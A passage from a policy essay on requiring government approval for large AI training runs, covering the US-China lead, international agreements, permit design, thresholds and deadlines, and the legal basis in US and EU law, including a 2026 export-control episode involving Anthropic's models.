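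Bessent argues that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use. On this view, an approval process gives a rival time to catch up and brings no benefit in return. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, also wants the United States to win, but he argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a country with a comfortable lead can give up part of it to work on safety, while one that is only just ahead cannot.

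Both views depend on how long approval takes and how often. Suppose American developers lead by seven months and one review delays them by two. Their lead falls to five months. Now suppose a new model normally takes six months and approval adds two months to every one. The developers then progress at 6/8, or 75%, of their old speed. If their rivals don't slow down:

months until the lead is gone = 7 ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 28

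Chinese developers learn from published American research and American models, so they might slow down a little too. If they progressed at 90% of their old speed, the lead would last about 47 months. If officials reviewed the plan while the developer was still preparing the run, approval might add almost no delay.

A country can also lose its lead suddenly if a rival steals a finished model instead of spending seven months catching up. Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company met the third of five security levels set out by the research organisation RAND, at which a company can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Approval that depends on better security could therefore protect the country's lead, even though it delays training. Chip exports can also shrink the lead. Trump suggested in November that he might let Nvidia sell its Blackwell chips to China after newer chips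 have overtaken them, perhaps within three years, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

People who mainly fear Chinese power will want to give up very little of the American lead. Those who think nobody can yet control a superintelligence see less value in building one first, since it would be just as dangerous in American hands. But they can't rely on the lead for long either. Barnett, who favours restraint, accepts that a country that slows down alone risks falling behind, and concludes that almost any kind of restraint will last only if countries check on each other.

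### Acting with other countries

The simplest arrangement would be a common threshold among allies. If the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU all required approval at 10^26 FLOP, a developer could not avoid approval by moving from one to another. A country could also pass its law early but have it take effect only after the others had passed theirs.

British Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes to use his country's presidency of the G20 group of large economies to agree on common AI standards. According to Enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which relays a Politico report, he wants a "pact" at the leaders' summit in Manchester in November 2027, and a source familiar with the government's discussions compares the approach to a coalition of the willing. The pact would need American and Chinese consent, but the Trump administration resists international regulation. Few people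 know what the pact would contain, so it may not cover approval of AI training at all.

Belfield proposes rewarding countries that join with access to the most advanced chips. An International AI Agency would certify each country's rules for frontier AI, and countries without certified rules could not import those chips. A register would identify every chip, and auditors would track chips from owner to owner. The import restriction would work well on a country like Malaysia, which wants data centres and can't make the chips. It would put less pressure on China, which is building its own chip industry and has ordered few H200s. It would put hardly any pressure on the United States unless Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan were willing to withhold the chips they make, or the crucial equipment and memory they supply, from their most powerful ally.

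China can also pressure the United States. After the November rule on rented chips, its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. It then extended a pause in its export curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips and military equipment, but it could end the pause.

A treaty with inspections could cover both countries. Barnett's version builds on the draft by Scher and colleagues. Governments would ban large training runs, move chips into monitored sites, and restrict research that makes powerful models cheaper to train. He expects trouble over inspecting military data centres, because no army wants a rival to inspect them. Governments might also stockpile chips before signing. If inspectors could not trust the monitoring, governments would, as a last resort, switch the chips off and let the other side check that they had no power, which would also end the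 chips' ordinary use.

Countries would have to agree to such a treaty before anyone had trained a dangerous model, because a government could never prove afterward that it had deleted every copy. The largest open models fit in about one terabyte, which is less than many portable drives hold. Barnett thinks diplomatic or economic pressure could deal with a few countries that refused to join, but the treaty could fail if those countries had enough chips.

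### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments are talking about AI but have not agreed to limit training. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, they set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and the Chinese government calls it AI.

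Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the US and China would each first need domestic rules requiring their large AI companies to report serious incidents. The two countries would then have to agree on which incidents to share with each other. In the same report, McGuire, the former export control official, says the modest results in September may be close to the most that relations now allow. He thinks China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up.

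Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Shared testing methods would help any later agreement, because two countries can't apply the same standard if they measure danger differently. But Bessent was talking about testing finished models, and neither country would need the other's consent to train or release one.

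Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, China said only that AI should remain under human control and did not mention military limits. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Checking a limit on training would be a much larger task and would require each country to let the other's inspectors into some of its most valuable buildings.

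## How could an approval system be designed, and would it be lawful?

If Congress required developers to get permission before making large AI investments, it would have to decide who must apply, what applicants must prove and what happens if officials don't respond. American courts would ask whether officials had the power to refuse and had used it fairly. European courts would ask whether investors could tell in advance when they needed permission.

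### Approve the company, the cluster or the run?

Regulators in other fields already give each of these kinds of permission.

| What the authority approves | Main gain | Main cost | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Nobody has to define where a training run starts and ends | An approved company can still start a dangerous run | Banking licences |
| The cluster | Construction is hard to hide, and the owner applies once | Officials don't yet know what the machines will do | Construction permits for nuclear reactors |
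| The run | Officials review a specific plan | Runs are hard to define, and there are more applications | Clinical trials of new drugs |

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue for regulating companies and object that training compute is a poor guide to what a model can do. A California bill, SB 1047, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, the month OpenAI introduced o1, a model that used reinforcement learning and worked for longer on each question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding but was almost certainly below the bill's threshold. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) similarly argues that compute was convenient to regulate while pre-training drove progress, because officials could track scarce chips and energy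 and roughly predict what a training run would produce.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also list questions that a legislature would have to answer before anyone could count the compute. Does the total include generating artificial training data, or work repeated after a crash? If a model keeps learning while customers use it, does all of that use count as training? If a regulated model produces a better design, does a small model built on that design need a permit?

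Some dangers come from how a developer operates rather than from any one model. A developer might let a hostile state steal a discovery that makes training far more efficient, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. Rules for the company can cover these failures, which rules for a training run may miss.

Their sample rule covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one, so it could apply to a new company before it has spent the money. But at the rental prices used earlier, a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs at most about $210 million, so a company could complete four in a year without being covered.

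A developer might also split its spending among subsidiaries to avoid the rule. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts can already treat linked companies as one, and that the split would be obvious because the United States has only five to ten frontier developers. They are more worried that dangerous abilities could spread to cheap models, which a rule based on high spending would not cover, and they admit they have no good answer to this.

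Their argument is about whom to regulate, and they don't take a position on whether developers should need permission. An authority that licenses companies could also require them to give notice of each large training run, with a fixed period for officials to object.

### Should the threshold move?

Companies can plan around a threshold fixed in a statute, but only the legislature can change it. The Institute for Law & AI uses the term "governance misspecification" for a legal rule that relies on a measure that doesn't capture what lawmakers cared about. A compute threshold could fail this way as training methods improve.

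American merger law shows that automatic adjustment can work. Companies must notify the government of deals above a certain value, which officials raise each year as the economy grows. This suits mergers, because a deal that is the same size relative to the economy raises roughly the same concerns each year. A compute threshold may need to fall instead, but a threshold set in dollars would allow more compute as prices fell. The California bill eventually covered only models whose training compute cost more than $100 million, so if the price of compute halved, a developer could use twice as much before reaching that limit.

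An expert panel could adjust the threshold instead, as Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest, but American rule-making is slow. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, describe the usual steps for an important regulation. The White House can take 90 days to review the draft, the public gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and the White House can take another 90 days to review the final version. These steps can take seven or eight months in total, not counting the time officials need to write the rule and answer comments.

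Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt an AI authority from these steps. The authority could then keep up with developers, but start-ups and universities would lose their main chance to object before a rule covered them. Congress could reduce this problem by writing a formula into the law and requiring public comment only when the authority wanted to depart from it.

### What would the applicant have to show?

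A safety case addresses the danger directly, but much of the evidence it needs doesn't exist before training. American nuclear regulators handle a similar problem by reviewing plants in two stages. A company can get a construction permit with a preliminary safety analysis, but needs a more complete one to get an operating licence.

Under this arrangement, officials may find it hard to refuse an operating licence once a company has spent millions on construction. Justice William Douglas gave this warning in 1961, when he dissented from a Supreme Court decision about the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit. The Atomic Energy Commission had let a company start building the reactor in 1956, before anyone had settled whether it could run safely. Labour unions sued, but the Court upheld the permit because the company would still need an operating licence. Officials later let the reactor operate, and in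 1966 some of its fuel melted, though nobody was hurt. One accident doesn't prove that the money already spent influenced the officials, but Douglas's concern applies equally to a finished AI cluster.

Inspectors can apply a security test before training starts, but a very secure company can still train a dangerous model.

Officials could also ask whether the project is in the public interest. That would let them consider jobs, electricity and competition as well as safety, but also refuse a project for almost any reason. The United States licenses broadcasters under a test of this kind. On a White House tape from September 1972, President Richard Nixon predicted serious trouble for the Washington Post when its television licences came up for renewal. People with links to Nixon later challenged some of those licences, and the Post kept them only after a long and expensive fight.

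The best tests for a first permit are probably the developer's security and its plan for stopping the run, because officials can check both. The developer could then add to its safety case at each planned pause in training.

### What if officials miss the deadline?

Under American merger law, companies usually have to wait 30 days after filing before they can merge. If officials ask for more information, the wait normally lasts until 30 days after the companies have provided it. The deal can then go ahead unless the government persuades a court to stop it. Similarly, drug companies can start a clinical trial 30 days after they apply, unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) puts it on hold. These rules protect applicants from slow officials, but an overloaded authority could let a dangerous project through without making a decision.

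Nuclear construction, by contrast, cannot begin until the regulator approves it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took about two years to approve construction of Hermes, a small test reactor in Tennessee.

Deadlines can also affect the decisions themselves. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers. The agency accepted deadlines in return, and approvals became much faster. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that the FDA approved an unusually large number of drugs just before its deadlines, and that these drugs were more likely to have safety problems later. The FDA disputed some of the data. Another possible explanation is that reviewers take longest over the drugs that are hardest to judge.

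An AI authority could use deemed approval, where a run is approved if the authority misses its deadline, for runs similar to ones the developer has already completed safely. It could require explicit approval for anything much larger. The authority could be allowed to extend the deadline once, with written reasons. Without that limit, officials could keep delaying a decision by asking more questions.

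### Who gets a permit if there aren't enough?

The authority needs to ration permits only if it limits total computing power. The Federal Communications Commission, which licenses the use of radio frequencies, has rationed licences in several ways. It used to hold hearings to decide which applicant would serve the public best, and these could take years. In the 1980s it awarded many mobile phone licences by lottery and received hundreds of thousands of applications, many from speculators. One group won the licence for Cape Cod and sold it to a telephone company for $41 million. Since 1994 the commission has auctioned most commercial licences, which is faster and raises money for the public.

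Auctioning AI permits would be risky because a developer that spends little on safety expects more profit from the same permit, so it can outbid a careful rival. The authority would need to check safety first and admit only developers that pass. A queue costs applicants less but rewards whoever applies first, which encourages companies to hoard permits, as Birla may have done in India. A competition like Singapore's could favour the safest applicants, but it would give officials more discretion. Under any of these methods, unused permits should expire.

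### Could a refused developer appeal?

Appeals can correct mistakes or expose favouritism, but they take time, and judges may have to review technical or classified evidence. In 2012 President Barack Obama ordered Ralls, a company with Chinese owners, to give up wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. Two years later, a federal appeals court ruled that the government should have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it respond. The law still didn't let the court review the president's judgement about national security.

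Congress would also have to decide who besides developers could appeal. The unions in the Fermi case could challenge a permit officials had granted. If only developers could sue an AI authority, its officials could be sued for refusing a permit but not for granting one, which would make approval the easier choice.

### An application for a $50 billion cluster

Suppose a developer wants to spend $50 billion on a cluster. At Abilene's cost per unit of computing power, that would buy the equivalent of about 1.6 million H100s. Running at 40% of peak speed, the cluster could perform 10^26 FLOP in less than two days.

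If the authority begins its review when the machines are ready, and they stand idle for 90 days, the developer loses:

- capital at 10% a year: $50 billion × 10% × 90 ÷ 365 ≈ $1.2 billion
- depreciation over five years: ($50 billion ÷ 5) × 90 ÷ 365 ≈ $2.5 billion

The total is about $3.7 billion, or $41 million a day. This estimate is somewhat too high, because buildings last longer than chips. If $15 billion were spent on buildings and power equipment that last 15 years, depreciation would be about $2 billion. The developer might also have other uses for the machines. If it could rent out three quarters of the capacity at a price that covered its costs, the original $3.7 billion would fall to about $0.9 billion.

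Now suppose the authority reviews the project before the developer orders any chips. The developer has spent $500 million on land, design and deposits. Tying up that money for 90 days costs about $12 million, and no chips lose value during the wait.

The project might still finish 90 days late. If the developer expected the cluster to be worth $10 billion more than it cost, getting that value 90 days later would cost about $250 million at the same interest rate, and more if customers went to a rival. There might be no delay if the authority did its review while the developer was waiting for a grid connection.

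The early reviewer would know much less, though. Developers often order chips a year or more before using them and release new models every few months, so the first model trained on the cluster might be several generations newer than anything the reviewer could test. The reviewer could check who owned the site, how the owner would protect it, and whether the contracts allowed a pause. Nobody would know yet what the model could do, how the developer would train it, or how much of the cluster would serve customers instead of training models.

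An early permit should therefore settle only whether the developer may build the cluster and under what conditions. The authority could then review each large training run shortly before it began. The money already spent would put less pressure on officials than it did with the Fermi 1 reactor, because a cluster can do other work if the authority refuses one run, while a reactor is useless without an operating licence.

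### Would approval favour the largest companies?

Few companies can afford to compete in frontier development, and the cost of applying for approval could leave even fewer. A $20 million application would add 13% to the cost of a $150 million training run, but would equal only about 0.04% of OpenAI's estimated compute spending this year. A high threshold would exempt most small developers, but not one growing quickly enough to challenge the leaders.

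Officials could also use their discretion to extract concessions. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, argues that an administration gains this power when it stands between a developer and its revenue. It might first ask for safeguards against cyberweapons, and later for an explanation of why a model disagrees with federal policy. As a warning, he cites China, where regulators began withholding approval until they were satisfied with a model's ideology as well as its safety. Loesel is writing about approval of releases, but a developer waiting to start training could face similar pressure. Large companies can hire more lobbyists, but they are also more valuable targets for politicians.

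An AI authority could choose and pay outside testers itself, a safeguard supported by evidence from pollution audits. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment in which auditors for some of the factories were assigned at random, received a fixed fee from a central fund, and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limits, and the factories reduced their pollution. To use this approach, an AI authority would have to find enough qualified testers who didn't depend on the developers for work.

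Relying on a company's own experts is riskier. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. After two crashes killed 346 people, Congress tightened the rules in 2020. An AI authority that couldn't afford its own experts might depend on developers in the same way.

Congress has also tried separating regulation from promotion. In the 1970s it split up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Critics have since blamed the new regulator for making reactors too slow and expensive to build. Separating the two roles can reduce industry influence, but it doesn't make officials good at weighing costs.

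The industry could also regulate itself under government supervision. The Cato Institute says existing government institutions are poorly equipped to evaluate frontier risks, and points to FINRA, a private body that regulates American securities brokers. Lawfare describes a similar body for AI, whose rules would bind all frontier developers. Developers could appeal its decisions to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. Lawfare argues that careful design can prevent capture by the industry. But FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, while an AI body might have ten members, all competing for the same customers.

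### Which American laws could support approval?

No existing law clearly lets federal officials require permission for AI training inside the United States. Mark and Scher think officials might be able to use the Defense Production Act, the basis for Biden's reporting rule, to collect information about large training runs or to give approved customers priority for scarce chips. But Congress wrote the act to secure supplies for national defence, so it would be a weak basis for stopping a developer from using chips it already owned.

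The Supreme Court has also made it harder for agencies to find new powers in old laws. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. The Court relied on it in 2022 to reject a federal plan that would have pushed power companies away from coal. In 2024 it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Mark and Scher have no doubt that approval of AI models would count as a major question. Congress could solve this problem by passing a statute that clearly requires approval.

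The November rule on rented chips shows the legal risk an agency takes without one. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had previously advised that export rules didn't cover providing computing capacity, because it was a service. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it power over such services but hasn't become law. BIS now treats a change from a permitted use of chips to a prohibited one as a transfer that needs a licence. That is easier to defend than regulating the service directly, because export law already covers the chips. But a court might reasonably ask why BIS wanted a new law if it already had the power.

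### The letter that led Anthropic to withdraw two models

The Commerce Department tested export law further on 12 June 2026, when it told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, its most powerful models at the time. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Mondaq (2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality in time, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

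Trump's order on voluntary reviews, which he had signed ten days earlier, allowed up to 30 days for each review and said it didn't create a licensing requirement.

The two sides disagree about what went wrong. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said a trusted partner had got around Fable's safeguards in a way that could make a cyberweapon work. He said Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic said the tester had found only a few minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find, and that the government had known about them before the release.

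The legal argument depends on whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter relied on two powers. One lets Commerce impose temporary controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other covers the risk that a product will reach military intelligence users in particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the letter covered all foreign nationals, including those from close allies. BIS had also concluded, in three opinions published between 2009 and 2014, that using software remotely wasn't an export if the user didn't receive the underlying technology.

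Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the government's position weak for similar reasons. Customers receive answers from the model but never see its parameters or source code. Commerce could reply that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on a huge number of its answers. But export rules don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States a program in machine-readable form as an export, even though an expert can sometimes work out the source code.

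Rozenshtein suggests a better argument for the government, which is that an individual answer might count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to build a cyberweapon. But the letter restricted the models as a whole and didn't identify any dangerous answers. Rozenshtein called the government's authority plausible on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, so he couldn't take its wording into account.

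On 26 June Commerce let a group of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, had sued to overturn the order. Because Commerce lifted the controls a week later, the court may never decide whether they were lawful.

The episode shows that the government can stop a model very quickly without a licensing law, but it also shows the problems with acting without agreed standards. Rozenshtein calls the letter "standardless" and wants Congress to set criteria and a process. Days before the letter arrived, Dario Amodei had similarly asked for the government to have the power to block models that outside testers found unacceptably dangerous, with protection against political favouritism. In August, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy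 group that favours AI rules, said the administration was still regularly preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria".

Export law would be a poor substitute for a training permit even if courts accepted Commerce's reading. A developer could train a model in Texas with American staff and use it internally without exporting anything.

### Would a permit restrict free speech?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to require permission before someone speaks. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, challenged rules that required a licence to publish his encryption code abroad. He won in the lower courts, but the appeals court later withdrew its ruling so that it could reconsider the case, so that ruling isn't binding. The Supreme Court has never settled when software counts as speech.

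Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the training algorithms that engineers write and discuss, but not a model's parameters, which nobody uses to communicate ideas. They also expect courts to protect the answers people use a model to produce as the users' own speech. A permit based on chip numbers and security would therefore be legally safer than one based on what the model might output. The government would have to meet a much stricter test if it refused a permit because of the political views expressed in a model's answers.

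Rules about equipment can violate free speech. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on ink and paper. The state exempted the first $100,000 worth that each publisher used in a year, so only a few large newspapers paid. A compute threshold would also single out a few large companies. The government could answer that it chose them because large training runs are more dangerous, whereas Minnesota had no comparable reason to tax only the largest newspapers.

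Mark and Scher say that if training counts as protected speech, a licensing system would generally need clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court, and the government would have to justify any refusal. A vague public-interest test with no deadline for decisions would be the easiest design to challenge.

The Constitution also requires a fair procedure before the government takes away someone's property. A developer probably has no right to a licence it has never held, but would have a stronger claim once it held one. Mark and Scher expect officials would usually have to offer a hearing before cancelling a licence, except when waiting would put the public in immediate danger. They suggest licences that expire unless the developer renews them, so that nobody gains a permanent right to train. They leave open whether the government might owe compensation to a developer that had already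 invested in a model it could not release.

### What would EU law require?

EU countries generally can't restrict investment from each other or from outside the EU, but they can make exceptions for public policy and public security. The EU's Court of Justice explained the limits of these exceptions in 2000 in Case C-54/99, *Église de scientologie*. The Church of Scientology in Paris and a related trust had challenged a French rule that required prior authorisation for foreign investments that could threaten public policy or public security.

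The court accepted that a government might need to approve some investments in advance, because it can be hard to find and block money once it has entered the country. But it ruled against the French law because the law described the investments so generally that investors couldn't tell when they needed permission. The court also said that a restriction must address a genuine and serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. Governments can't use such restrictions for purely economic aims, and anyone affected must have access to a legal remedy.

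A French rule requiring approval for "AI investments that may endanger the public" would probably fail for the same reason. A rule covering foreign investment in any cluster above 10^20 FLOP/s, with published security standards and a right to go to court, would be much easier to defend.

The government would still have to show that a milder rule wouldn't work. The court's point about money is less convincing for a data centre, which takes many months to build and can't be moved quickly. If investors had to notify the government before building, officials would usually have time to stop a dangerous project. Prior approval is easier to justify for a training run that a large cluster could finish in a few days.

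The case concerns investment that crosses a border, so it normally wouldn't help a French company building in France with its own money. Such a company could instead rely on the EU AI Act, which, according to its opening text, prevents member states from restricting the development of AI systems unless the act allows it. France would therefore have trouble introducing its own training licence, and supporters of such a licence would probably have to persuade the EU to change the act.
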